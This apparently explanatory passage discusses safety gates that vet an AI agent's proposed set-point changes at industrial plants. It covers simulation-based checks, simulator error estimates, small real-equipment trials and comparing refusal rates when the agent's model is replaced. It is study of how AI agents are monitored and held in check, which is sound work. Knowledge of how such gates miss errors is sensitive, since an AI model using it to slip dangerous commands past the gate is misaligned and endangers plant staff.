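Simulation results may not carry over even to a real plant of the same design. Vyas and Mercangöz gave their simulation-based gate a model that matched the simulated plant. Alhazmi's gate compared six-hour forecasts with and without each proposed change. The forecasts started from the plant's exact state and included the current disturbance. That information isn't available at any real plant, and Alhazmi presents the results as an upper bound on what prediction can achieve. Even with perfect forecasts, a series of separately checked changes could destabilize the liquid level in one vessel.

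A plant could first measure its simulator's errors. Suppose the gate's simulator predicts that a request will take the reactor to a peak of 172 °C, 8 °C below the safety system's limit. Engineers could replay 60 past set-point changes in the simulator and compare the predicted peaks with the measured ones. If no error exceeded 5 °C, the 3/n rule would put the share of larger errors below 5%, provided future changes resembled past ones. That evidence would be good enough for avoiding unnecessary shutdowns, but much weaker than the evidence supporting the feed valve.

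Tests on real equipment can also be affected by conditions that a simulator may omit. Two of Joo and Kim's six temperature runs missed their target, and both started after other researchers' daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm. In one run the agent issued no commands, and the other ended early after repeated refusals, so the results don't show whether the target was reachable. The plant posed much less danger than a reactor, and 14 runs are too few to estimate how often the gate would pass a dangerous command.

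A gate must keep working when the agent's model, the plant or the rules change. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with such changes. Only one of those 14 tested its method together with a physical process, real or simulated. None of the 29 papers that dealt only with adversarial safety did this or offered a safety case. One reviewer selected all the papers, so some relevant work may be missing.

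For now, when a supplier replaces the model, a plant can take the precaution of sending a few hundred old requests to the new agent, with the gate connected but the controller disconnected, and comparing the gate's refusals with those for the old agent. If the gate refused 5% of the old agent's proposals and refuses 40% of the new one's, the operators should find out why before reconnecting the controller. A similar refusal rate would be weaker evidence that nothing important has changed, because the new agent might make different mistakes that the gate doesn't catch.
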